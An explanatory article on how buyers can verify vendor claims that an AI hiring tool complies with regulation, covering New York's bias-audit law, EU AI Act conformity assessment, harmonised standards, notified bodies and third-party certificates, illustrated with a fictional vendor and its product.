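# Verifying vendor claims that an AI product complies with regulation

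## What a claim of compliance says, and who can check it

Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) products often tell their customers that the products comply with AI regulation. Verifying such a claim means establishing from evidence that a particular product meets particular rules. This work is part of an older field, conformity assessment, which includes testing, inspecting and certifying everything from water pipes to food factories. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, publish the field's vocabulary, *Conformity assessment* (2020), which defines conformity assessment as the demonstration that something fulfils specified requirements.

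Regulation specific to AI is recent. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which bars employers from using software to help choose whom to hire unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law, describes it as the first of its kind in the world. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include recruitment software unless its role is minor.

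Assessors have had little time to build methods for any of this. In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) contrast AI with finance and healthcare, where auditors have established tools and metrics. The obstacles they list include models whose workings are hard to explain and developers who keep poor records of how they built them. Buyers have a further problem, because the vendor keeps the model, its training data and most of the paperwork.

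### The hiring tool and the five parts of its claim

Tarnbrook, a fictional vendor, sells Tarnbrook Rank, which reads job applications, scores each one and recommends whom to interview. Tarnbrook's website describes the product as "EU AI Act compliant, ISO 42001 certified and independently bias-audited". A fictional logistics company that hires in Rotterdam and New York is thinking of buying it.

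The three phrases are too incomplete to be true or false. Each needs to specify the product version, the rule, the requirement within the rule, the date, and whose evidence supports the statement.

The version matters because vendors retrain and update their models, and a test of January's model is weak evidence about June's. Under EU law, a provider (the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name) must sign a declaration of conformity. *Annex V*, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists what the declaration must contain, starting with the system's name and type and any further reference needed to identify and trace it. "ISO 42001 certified" doesn't identify a system, because ISO 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US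 standards institute NIST, explains that certifiers of management systems assess an organisation's policies and procedures within a stated scope. Tarnbrook's certificate therefore covers Tarnbrook, or some part of it, and not any version of Rank.

The claim "bias-audited" is incomplete in a different way, because it names no rule. In New York the term has a legal meaning, but elsewhere it could refer to any test an auditor chose to run. Even in New York, according to *Null Compliance*, the city's audits measure only one type of bias, unequal selection rates, and only by race and gender, so an audit can fully comply with the law without covering age or disability. Carnahan and Phelps give another example of a requirement that is too narrow, a safety standard for coffee pots that covers the cord but not the heating element.

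What "EU AI Act compliant" can mean depends on the date of the claim. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations for employment systems, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. So in December 2026, Tarnbrook can say at most that Rank already meets high-risk requirements that do not yet bind it.

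Under the Act, the evidence of compliance will usually be Tarnbrook's own. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) sets out which procedure applies to which system. Providers of employment systems follow an internal control procedure that involves no outside body.

With the details filled in, the first phrase might read: "Tarnbrook declares, on its own assessment, that Rank 4.2 met the requirements of Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act on 1 November 2026." This wording is less effective as advertising, but a buyer can use it to ask for the assessment and to check whether the version on offer is still 4.2.

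### Who checks, and what they issue

People in conformity assessment classify checks by the checker's relation to the product. A *first-party* check is done by the organisation that provides the product, as when Tarnbrook's engineers measure Rank's error rate. Under ISO/IEC's definition, a consultant who acts for Tarnbrook and under its control is also doing first-party work. A *second-party* check is done by someone with a user's interest in the product. The logistics company would be doing one if it ran two hundred old applications through Rank and compared the results with its recruiters' decisions. ISO/IEC also counts some regulators as second parties because they represent users. A *third-party* check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product, such as a certification company, regardless of who pays for the check.

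Five words for the checking and its results are easy to confuse, and sales material does confuse them.

An *audit* is a process in which someone gathers information about a thing and objectively evaluates how far it meets requirements fixed beforehand. An auditor who takes fifty of Rank's recommendations and looks for each one in the log is carrying out a small audit. A product that failed its audit has still been audited, which is one reason to ask for the report.

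An *attestation* is a statement, issued after a review and a decision, that the thing assessed fulfils the requirements. An example would be a signed letter from the same auditor stating that Rank records every recommendation it makes. According to ISO/IEC's vocabulary, such a statement does not in itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee.

A *declaration* is an attestation by the provider, like the EU declaration of conformity that Tarnbrook would sign. A *certificate* is an attestation by a third party, like Tarnbrook's for ISO 42001. Carnahan and Phelps write that declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, or where noncompliant products face penalties and recalls. The EU classes hiring software as high-risk but still lets providers assess it themselves, so the value of a declaration for Rank depends heavily on penalties and recalls.

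*Accreditation* is formal recognition that an assessor is competent to do a stated kind of assessment. It applies to the assessor, not the product. Germany's national accreditation body, DAkkS, where Jacobs and colleagues work, might accredit a company to certify management systems. That would be a reason to take the company's certificates seriously, though only for management systems. New York City has no equivalent step for bias auditors. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), confirms that they don't need the department's approval.

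"Compliant" is not one of these five things, and ISO/IEC's vocabulary expressly leaves out the concept of compliance. A vendor who uses the word has not told the buyer whether a declaration, a certificate or nothing supports the claim.

### Four kinds of requirement

How far anyone can check a claim also depends on what the rule requires. Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems as amended in July 2026. They fall roughly into four kinds.

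Some claims are measurable. Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. If Tarnbrook states that Rank agrees with experienced recruiters on 88% of applications, a buyer can have experienced recruiters assess a set of applications and count how often Rank agrees with them.

The central measure in New York's bias audits, the *impact ratio*, is of this kind too. It compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

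impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply through Rank, and it recommends 150 of the men and 96 of the women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, and the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80. For tools that only give scores, the city's rule replaces the selection rate with the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

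An audit's result depends on how the auditor groups people. In a worked example in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". The ratio for women against men is 0.82. When the auditor divides the same applicants by sex and ethnicity together, as the rule also requires, the ratio for Asian women is 0.33, a disparity that the 0.82 doesn't show. But the 0.33 is unreliable because there are only twelve Asian women, three of whom scored above the median. If a fourth had, all else equal, the ratio would have been 0.44. Neither the 0.82 nor the 0.33 is a pass or a fail, since Local Law 144 requires no particular action on the results, although anti-discrimination law still applies.

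Other requirements concern records and documents. Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime, and Article 11 requires technical documentation. An assessor can open Rank to see whether it has a log, and can ask for the documentation to see whether the vendor provides it.

Procedural requirements are about what people do over time. Article 9 requires a risk management system that runs throughout the product's life, with regular review. Testing the software won't show whether anyone at Tarnbrook reviewed the risks last spring. The evidence is in minutes, dated decisions and the memories of staff, and it takes more than one visit to tell whether staff follow the process routinely or only when someone is checking.

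The last kind is evaluative, because the rule requires something "appropriate", "sufficient" or "acceptable" and somebody has to judge whether the product meets that standard. Human oversight is the clearest example. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively, through measures commensurate with its risks, autonomy and context of use. They should be able to override its output and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

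Rank shows recruiters a ranked list with an override button. A tester can confirm that the button works and count how often recruiters use it. If they override, say, 2% of recommendations, that could mean the tool is very good or that recruiters have stopped reading applications. A better experiment would insert fifty plainly wrong rankings into the list and count how many the recruiters catch. If they catch thirty, the tester has learned something useful about oversight at this company, but still can't say whether 60% is appropriate. The Act sets no number, and the answer depends on how much a wrongly rejected applicant loses, what a second reader would cost, and how well recruiters did before they had Rank.

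The answer also varies by buyer. Article 14 allows some oversight measures to be left to the deployer (the organisation using the system). A recruiter with twenty applications a day may oversee Rank well, while one with nine hundred may not, even with the same software. Tarnbrook would have to watch its customers work to know how well they oversee it.

A standards committee could set a threshold of, say, 80%, and a test would then show whether Rank met it. But the committee would have made the judgment instead of the tester, and people could still dispute it. Tests are better at showing that a product does not comply. If the override button does nothing, the oversight is plainly inadequate.

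Many articles combine measurable requirements with ones that call for judgment. Article 15 requires providers to state a measurable accuracy figure and also requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy. Article 9 requires tests against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, and those thresholds must be appropriate to the system's purpose. A vendor can therefore report truthfully that its product passed every test when the disagreement is over whether its thresholds were appropriate.

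### Who can see what

Even a measurable requirement can be checked only by someone with access to what is being measured. The table shows who usually has that access for a tool like Rank once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, assuming the vendor hires the private auditor.

| | Buyer | Private auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Outputs, and the accuracy figures in the instructions | Outputs; the inside only if the contract allows | Technical documentation, with deeper access by legal demand |
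| Training data | At most a description | Documents or samples from the vendor | Documentation, and the data on demand |
| Logs | Those from its own use | Extracts from the vendor | On demand |
| Staff | Sales and support | Interviews that the vendor arranges | Questions during an investigation |

The EU AI Act gives buyers little information by design. Article 13 entitles deployers to instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, limits and known risks, and include details of the training data only where appropriate. The fuller technical documentation is for the authorities and for notified bodies, which member states designate to carry out third-party assessments. Regulators have the broadest access on paper, but they have to open a case before they can use most of it.

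The auditor's column varies most because the term "independent audit" covers very different jobs. Verma and colleagues describe external audits as rigorous examinations of data sets, models, documentation and logs, sometimes with interviews. A New York bias auditor can complete the minimum calculations from a spreadsheet of applicants, groups and outcomes, without seeing the model.

Only the buyer can easily see how the tool behaves with its own applicants and recruiters. ISO/IEC's vocabulary separates *verification*, which confirms that a claim about past events or results is true, from *validation*, which confirms that a claim about a future use is plausible. New York lets an employer that has never used a tool rely on an audit of other employers' data. If the logistics company does so, it may have a verified figure for how Rank treated other companies' applicants. A claim that Rank will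 treat applicants for the company's warehouse jobs the same way needs validation, and the company will have no data of its own on that until it has run the tool.

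## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale in the EU, it must be checked against the AI Act's requirements, and who does the check depends on what the system does. The provider of a hiring tool does it itself. The provider of a face recognition system may have to hire a notified body. For AI in a medical device, the check is part of the assessment that medical device law already requires.

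### Annex VI: the provider assesses itself

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses in eight points. Point 1 covers biometrics, and points 2 to 8 cover critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. Systems under points 2 to 8 must follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI, according to *Article 43*, the European Commission's online copy of the provision. This includes Rank, which is an employment system under point 4.

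Annex VI has three steps. Tarnbrook verifies that its quality management system (its documented procedures for designing, testing, changing and monitoring its products) meets Article 17. It examines Rank's technical documentation to judge whether Rank meets the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. It also verifies that its actual design process and its plan for monitoring Rank after sale match the documentation.

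A compliance manager at Tarnbrook might work through the file for Rank 4.2 article by article. Under logging, she finds a specification and a sample log, and can finish in an hour. Under human oversight, she finds a description of the override button and a two-page guide for recruiters. She has to decide whether these make oversight effective, knowing that a "no" would delay the launch. Annex VI doesn't prescribe a test, a sample size or any qualification for the person who decides. Tarnbrook has to keep the documentation for ten years in case an authority wants it, but doesn't have to submit it unless asked.

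Her conclusions also depend on other companies. If Rank runs on a language model that Tarnbrook rents from an AI lab, she can't describe that model's training data from her own knowledge. Article 25 requires the two companies to specify in writing what information and technical access the lab will provide. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment, made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. It also let more companies document their systems on a simplified form, including "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small and medium-sized category. A small vendor's declaration may therefore have less documentation behind it than the same declaration from a large vendor.

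### Annex VII: a notified body assesses

A provider that uses a notified body submits two applications, one for its quality management system and one for the technical documentation of the particular AI system. With each, it declares in writing that it hasn't lodged the same application with another notified body. This stops it from applying to several bodies at once and choosing the most lenient assessment.

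The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out what the notified body may see of the system, starting with documents and ending with the model:

1. The notified body examines the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data, as far as its task requires. This can be through a remote connection.
3. It can require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
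4. It can examine the model, including its parameters, only if this is necessary, all other reasonable means have proved insufficient, and it has given reasons for its request.

Suppose a face recognition provider reports one false match in 100,000 comparisons. The notified body finds that only 3% of the faces in the test data belong to people over 70. It asks for a test on older faces, finds the result unconvincing, and runs another with its own photographs. It may then know the error rate for older people well enough to decide without ever seeing the model's parameters. Stopping there is reasonable for an error rate, but less reasonable for a fault that ordinary tests don't trigger, because the notified body would have to justify a request for the parameters before it had found anything wrong.

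If the system passes, the notified body issues a "Union technical documentation assessment certificate", which identifies the system and gives the conclusions and any conditions. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years before renewal. If the system fails, the provider receives detailed reasons and, if the fault is in the training data, must retrain the system before applying again. After certification, the notified body periodically audits the provider's quality management system. It can also retest the AI system and visit the premises where the provider develops it.

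A market surveillance authority (the public body that checks products already on the market) takes the notified body's place when Annex VII applies to a biometric system that the provider intends for police forces, immigration or asylum authorities, or EU institutions.

The amendment also puts the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, in charge of third-party assessments for two groups of systems. The first is systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions that include regulated products. The second is systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine. For example, an AI lab that sold an emotion recognition system based on its own model would apply to the Commission. But the amendment requires the Commission to entrust the assessments to notified bodies, which the provider pays directly. The AI Office's main power over a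 notified body is to withdraw the work if the body does it badly. These changes do not require third-party assessment of hiring tools.

### Products that have their own safety law

Some high-risk AI systems are products under EU safety law, such as medical devices, or safety components of products such as lifts and toys. Under Article 43(3), the provider follows the conformity assessment procedure in the law for that product, and the assessment also covers the AI Act's requirements. For example, the notified body that assesses tumour-detection software as a medical device also examines its training data, logs and how doctors can oversee it.

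The amendment rewrote this paragraph of Article 43, although the Commission's online copy still shows the earlier wording. The new version adds an assessment of the provider's quality management system and extends Annex VII's periodic audits to these products. The amendment also removed machinery from the list. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

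Some product laws, such as toy safety law, let a manufacturer do without a notified body if it has followed harmonised standards. The amendment confirms that a manufacturer keeps this option when its product contains high-risk AI, but only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself), covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Nobody can yet meet that condition, because no such set of standards exists.

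### The declaration, the CE marking and the database entry

Once Tarnbrook has assessed Rank, it signs the EU declaration of conformity, which states that Tarnbrook issues it on its sole responsibility. The declaration also lists any harmonised standards Tarnbrook relied on and any notified body that took part, with its certificate. The signature establishes that Tarnbrook is responsible, so it can't later blame the consultant who filled in the forms. The signature is much weaker evidence of how Rank behaves, because Tarnbrook did the checking itself.

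The CE marking is the provider's own indication that the product conforms to the EU laws that require the marking, and no authority grants it. Software can display it digitally, for instance in its interface. If a notified body took part in the assessment, its four-digit identification number follows the letters "CE". Rank's marking would have no number, and the provider of a hiring tool that displayed one would need to explain why.

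Article 49 also requires providers of most Annex III systems to register them in an EU database before sale. The entry describes the system's purpose, its inputs and how it works, and includes copies of the declaration and the instructions for use. Most of the database is public, though entries for policing and migration systems are not. The provider enters the information itself, so an entry doesn't show that anyone has checked the system. The entry is useful to the logistics company because it records Tarnbrook's public claim about a named system. The company can compare the version in the declaration with the version on offer without asking the sales department.

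A provider can also register a system as not high-risk if it falls under Annex III but plays only a minor role in decisions. These entries used to require a short summary of the provider's grounds. The amendment removed this requirement, so the public can now see which exemption the provider relies on but not the provider's reasoning. Authorities can still request the full assessment. Rank doesn't qualify for the exemption because it scores applicants from their personal data, which is profiling, and any Annex III system that profiles people is high-risk under Article 6.

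### When a change requires a new assessment

Software vendors change their products often, so the rule on changes determines how long an assessment stays useful. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

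Changing the colours on Rank's dashboard would not be a substantial modification. Replacing its language model almost certainly would be, because the accuracy and bias figures in the file belong to the old model. Selling Rank as a way to choose employees for redundancy almost certainly would be too, even if the software stayed the same, because its purpose would be different.

The Act makes an exception for systems that keep learning: changes are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Tarnbrook could write, for example, that Rank will adjust its weights every week in response to recruiters' decisions, and that Tarnbrook will withdraw any update that takes accuracy below 85% or an impact ratio below 0.80. Updates within those limits would need no new assessment. The exception would not apply if the documentation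 said only that the model "may improve over time", because Tarnbrook would not have determined the changes in advance.

Under Annex VII, the provider must inform its notified body of any change that could affect compliance. The notified body then decides whether to add a supplement to the certificate or require a new assessment. Under Annex VI, Tarnbrook alone decides whether a change requires a new assessment. The logistics company could ask for a list of every change since the date on the declaration, with Tarnbrook's reasons for treating each one as minor.

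A buyer can also take on the provider's duties by accident. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it substantially modifies Rank or sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants. It would then have to do the Annex VI assessment itself. The amended article requires the original provider to help by supplying documentation, known failure modes and access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one, so anyone planning to screen applicants with a chatbot should check its terms of use for such a restriction.

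### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The compliance manager at Tarnbrook had little guidance in deciding what "effective" oversight means. EU product law normally fills such gaps with harmonised standards. The European Commission, in a reply to a European Ombudsman inquiry, traces this method to 1985, when EU lawmakers began to put only essential requirements into legislation and leave the technical detail to standards. The Commission requests a standard, a European standards organisation writes it, and the Commission reviews it. If the review is favourable, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

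After publication, a provider that follows the standard benefits from a *presumption of conformity*, which means that authorities assume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. With a standard on accuracy, Tarnbrook could show that it had followed the prescribed method, instead of having to argue from first principles that agreeing with recruiters on 88% of applications is accurate enough. An authority that disagreed would have to explain what was wrong. Following a standard is voluntary, and a provider can demonstrate conformity in other ways.

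So far one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, has this effect. Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, records that it became applicable on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its reference. CEN and CENELEC, the two organisations that adopted the standard, explain in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) that it covers how a provider of AI systems defines, implements and maintains a quality management system. They describe it as part of a broader suite of standards.

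EN 18286 corresponds to Article 17 of the Act. Tarnbrook's ISO 42001 certificate is no substitute for it, because BSI (2026), a British standards and certification company, found nothing in ISO 42001 that meets Article 17's requirements on reporting serious incidents or communicating with authorities. But EN 18286, like ISO 42001, covers an organisation's procedures, so Tarnbrook could follow it in full, gain the presumption of conformity with Article 17, and still sell a tool that is bad at picking candidates. No provider has a presumption of conformity to rely on for data quality, logging, human oversight or accuracy.

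The missing standards affect the choice of procedure for biometric systems but not for hiring tools, which follow Annex VI in any case. Article 43(1) lets a biometrics provider choose between self-assessment and a notified body if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications to show that it meets the requirements of Section 2 (Articles 8 to 15). If neither exists, the provider must use Annex VII, which involves a notified body. EN 18286 doesn't give providers this choice, because it is about quality management, which Article 17 covers in Section 3. If the high-risk rules applied today, every provider of a high-risk biometric system would need a notified body, even one that fully followed EN 18286.

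It will be less clear whether a provider can assess itself if standards arrive one at a time. If, for example, there are standards for data and logging by late 2027 but none for accuracy, a provider of a biometric system might argue that it needs a notified body only for accuracy. The rule for regulated products requires standards that cover *all* the Section 2 requirements, but the rule for biometrics omits "all". The text also gives the argument some support, because where the Commission has published a standard with a restriction, Annex VII applies only to the restricted part. But a provider with no accuracy standard to apply has not used standards to show that it meets Section 2. On this second reading, the notified body's assessment would not be limited to accuracy, which seems the safer outcome for a provider to plan around and for a buyer to expect.

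### Who writes the standards

Vendors have a reason to influence standards that give them a legal advantage, and the committee drafting the AI standards is not easy to observe. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the Commission to publish the drafting experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants disclose which clients they represent. It relied partly on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, which it read as making harmonised standards part of EU law.

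In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the process and check the finished standards. Seven of its officials are registered as observers on the committee, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. But the Commission described standardisation as a private, market-driven activity and said it may not interfere with technical content. The campaign group had earlier asked for the experts' affiliations, and the Commission's services said they held no documents showing them.

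The case ended on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published two days later, reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, had nonetheless asked the Commission for improvements concerning the organisations that develop the standards.

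The campaign group's complaint doesn't show that companies have weakened any standard. Companies also employ many of the people who know how to test AI, so a committee without them would probably write worse standards. But when a vendor reports that it met a standard's accuracy threshold, a buyer would want to know whether the vendor's employees helped choose that threshold, and at present may have no way to find out.

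### The supply of notified bodies

Certification companies advertise several kinds of official recognition, but only notified bodies can issue certificates under Annex VII. To become one, a company usually gets accredited first. A national authority must then designate it for particular types of AI system and notify the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the company has an accreditation certificate for this purpose, or two months if it relied on other evidence. The company may not act as a notified body until that period has passed.

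DEKRA and BSI, two large certifiers, hold many kinds of accreditation and are notified bodies for medical devices. Neither status entitles them to certify a face recognition system under the AI Act, for which each would need a separate notification. The Commission must publish the list of bodies notified under the Act, with their identification numbers and the activities they may carry out, and it keeps such lists in a public database called NANDO. A press release about accreditation is not evidence that a company is on the list.

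Under an interim arrangement for regulated products, a body already notified under a product law, such as medical device law, may also assess the AI in those products if an authority has checked certain aspects of its independence and competence. The European Union's amending regulation requires such bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. According to a recital, the interim power should last for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end about six months before the AI rules for products begin to apply. The binding article sets only the application deadline and doesn't state that the power ends on that day. A body that applies on time can therefore argue that it may continue assessing AI while its application is pending.

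Buyers can also use the amendment to detect one kind of false claim. A new Annex XIV lists the codes that define what a notified body may assess. Eleven codes correspond to product laws, and three to biometric systems for remote identification, categorisation and emotion recognition. Eight more describe underlying technologies, such as systems that process text, and apply in combination with the others. No code is for employment, education or credit, so no notified body can be designated to assess hiring tools. DEKRA or BSI could still review Rank under a private contract, but Tarnbrook would be making a false claim if it presented the result as a notified body's certificate under the AI Act.

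### The new dates and the systems already on sale

The postponement to 2 December 2027 applies to all Annex III systems, not only hiring tools. For AI in regulated products, the high-risk rules start on 2 August 2028. The European Union postponed the rules because, according to its recitals, the standards, national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment were late.

The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 43 and the articles on the declaration, the CE marking and registration are in Section 5, so they have formally applied since August 2026. They have little effect for now because the provider's duty to carry out an assessment (Section 3) and the requirements to assess against (Section 2) are both postponed.

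Article 111 is less noticed but matters more to buyers. It applies the Act to high-risk systems already on the market before the new date of 2 December 2027 only if their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, one unit is enough to qualify, so if Tarnbrook lawfully sells a single copy of Rank 4.2 before that date, it can go on selling the same version to new customers without any conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

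This gives vendors a reason to launch before December 2027 and then describe every update as minor. A recital of the original Act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so replacing Rank's language model in 2028 should end the exemption. But Tarnbrook would be the first to judge whether the exemption had ended. The logistics company might use Rank for years without Tarnbrook ever being legally required to make a declaration.

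### The dispute over self-assessment

Defenders of self-assessment can point first to the cost and limited supply of certification. Notified bodies charge fees, and the EU has been slow to set up the system that designates them. If every hiring, credit and exam-marking tool needed a certificate, careful vendors would wait in the same queue as careless ones, and the fees would burden small vendors most. According to a recital of the original Act, certifiers' experience is in product safety, and the risks here are of a different nature. A laboratory that can test a lift's brakes has no particular skill in judging whether a recruiter will overrule a tool's ranking of candidates. Certificates also go out of date quickly when products change every month, whereas a market surveillance authority can examine the version in use.

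The main objection is that the people harmed by a lenient self-assessment have no part in it. A rejected applicant doesn't see Rank's file or, usually, her own score. She can't tell from one rejection that Rank selects women at 60% of the rate for men, because the disparity appears only when someone compares hundreds of applications. Complaints are therefore a poor trigger for later surveillance, and the authorities responsible for that surveillance are among the institutions that were set up late, which led to the postponement.

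Article 43 is also inconsistent. For biometrics, the absence of standards is a reason to require an outside assessor, but providers of hiring tools, which lack the same standards, decide alone what "appropriate" accuracy is. Without a standard, a notified body would have no better basis than the provider for choosing between 85% and 90%, but many mistakes don't involve thresholds. If Tarnbrook had accidentally tested Rank on applications from its training data, the accuracy figure would be inflated whatever the threshold, and an assessor with access to both data sets could discover the overlap.

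Article 43(6) lets the Commission move any of the uses in points 2 to 8 to Annex VII, or to parts of it, after considering how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have the capacity. The Commission would also have to add codes to Annex XIV, which the amendment allows. Applying only parts of Annex VII, such as the examination of documents and data sets, to hiring tools would catch errors like the one above at less cost than the full procedure.

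For now, the shortage of notified bodies is a strong argument for self-assessment. But it justifies self-assessment only if authorities check enough declarations to make a careless one risky, and nobody can know before the rules apply whether they will. In the meantime, the logistics company has good reason to run its own test on old applications, regardless of what Tarnbrook declares.

### What "AI Act compliant" can mean in December 2026

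Tarnbrook's phrase could be true in the very weak sense that Rank breaks none of the rules already in force. These include the Act's prohibitions, one of which bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work. A tool that scores written applications can comply with the current rules without any of the logging, oversight or accuracy that the high-risk rules will require.

It could also mean that Tarnbrook has carried out the Annex VI steps early for a named version and believes that version passes. That would have some value, and the logistics company could ask to see the reasoning on oversight and accuracy, where Tarnbrook had the most discretion. Tarnbrook might add that its quality management system follows EN 18286. It could not truthfully say that a notified body has certified Rank under the Act, that the EU has approved it, or that a harmonised standard supports its accuracy figures.

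The phrase leaves unclear whether Tarnbrook intends to meet the high-risk rules or rely on the exemption for systems already on sale. The logistics company can find out by asking for a contractual promise that Tarnbrook will sign an EU declaration of conformity for the version in use by 2 December 2027. A vendor that has done the Annex VI work should be able to promise this easily.

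## Certificates and audit reports from third parties

Until Tarnbrook signs an EU declaration, most of the evidence it can send a buyer comes from outside firms. The logistics company asks for everything available and receives an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a SOC 2 report, an "AI Act readiness" certificate and a New York bias audit. Even if all four are genuine, they don't establish that Rank meets the AI Act's high-risk requirements, because each covers something narrower or different.

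### The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. Tarnbrook has to define which parts of its business the system covers, assess the risks of its products and their effects on people, audit itself, and have its managers review the results. An annex lists controls on matters such as data quality and information for users. Tarnbrook chooses the ones it needs and records its reasons in a "statement of applicability".

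The certifier first reads Tarnbrook's documents and then checks whether staff follow them. For Rank, an auditor might pick three releases and ask for the risk assessment and bias test that Tarnbrook's own procedure requires before each one. She would check whether Tarnbrook ran the tests and acted on the results. She wouldn't normally rerun the tests herself, and the standard sets no minimum impact ratio for Rank. The certificate usually lasts three years, with a shorter surveillance audit each year, and Tarnbrook may release dozens of versions in that time.

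ISO/IEC 42006, a separate standard published in 2025, adds AI-specific rules to the general ISO/IEC standard for bodies that certify management systems. It requires audit teams to be competent in AI and governs how certifiers calculate the length of an audit. These rules make it less likely that someone who knows only quality paperwork will certify an AI company. Certificates from 2024 predate the standard, so a buyer who receives one could ask who was on the audit team and how many days they spent.

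ISO 42001 gives no presumption of conformity because, unlike EN 18286, it isn't a harmonised standard. The certificate also doesn't prove compliance with the Act, because ISO 42001 lets an organisation set its own objectives and decide how much risk is acceptable, whereas the AI Act requires protection for applicants whether or not Tarnbrook considers it a priority. The certificate can still help an authority or a buyer. For example, if an auditor saw dated minutes of Tarnbrook's risk reviews, that is some evidence that Tarnbrook reviews risks regularly, as Article 9 requires.

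### The SOC 2 report

A SOC 2 report covers a company's controls over its systems and the data in them. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants created the format, and a licensed accounting firm examines the controls against the institute's criteria. Every report includes security, and the vendor chooses whether to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or "processing integrity" (whether a system processes data completely and accurately).

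In a Type 1 report, the accountants assess whether the controls were suitably designed and in place on a single date. In a Type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Suppose Tarnbrook's rule is that departing employees lose access to applicants' data within a day. The accountants might check 25 former employees and find that two kept their accounts for a week. They would list this as an exception but could still give a favourable overall opinion, so a buyer needs to read the table of tests as well as the opinion at the front.

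The accountants issue an opinion, which can be unfavourable, although sales staff often call the result "SOC 2 certification". If Tarnbrook uses the common "carve-out" method, which leaves out suppliers, the accountants don't test controls at the cloud company that stores the applications or the AI lab whose model scores them. The report lists controls that customers must operate themselves, such as removing their former recruiters' access to Rank.

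For the AI Act, a SOC 2 report is useful mainly as evidence about cybersecurity, which Article 15 covers along with accuracy. A report on processing integrity may not show whether a product is accurate, because accountants could confirm that Rank scored every application it received without learning whether the scores were accurate.

### Readiness certificates

Certifiers have also begun to sell voluntary certificates tied to the AI Act. These come closer to what the logistics company wants to know, because the certifier examines a product. TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, offers one to vendors who want an independent assessment before the mandatory procedure. It reviews the technical documentation and confirms that the product meets "some or all" of the Act's general technical requirements.

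A certificate may cover only some of the Act's requirements. One that covers logging and documentation could be accurate even if the product has poor human oversight. The buyer needs to know which articles the certifier assessed, which version of the product, and when. A certificate issued before July 2026 may also refer to the Act as it stood before the amendment.

TÜV SÜD states that its readiness certificate doesn't replace the EU declaration of conformity or entitle the manufacturer to use the CE marking. However, it also tells vendors in its announcement that products in higher risk classes need a notified body, although providers of hiring tools, which are high-risk, assess their own products. A vendor who repeated the announcement could give a buyer the false impression that the certificate is the first stage of an official approval.

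### Limited and reasonable assurance

Two reports on the same claim can rest on very different amounts of work. For *reasonable assurance*, accountants gather enough evidence to state a conclusion directly, as in "In our opinion, the controls operated effectively." For *limited assurance*, they do less and state only that they found no sign of a problem, as in "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe otherwise."

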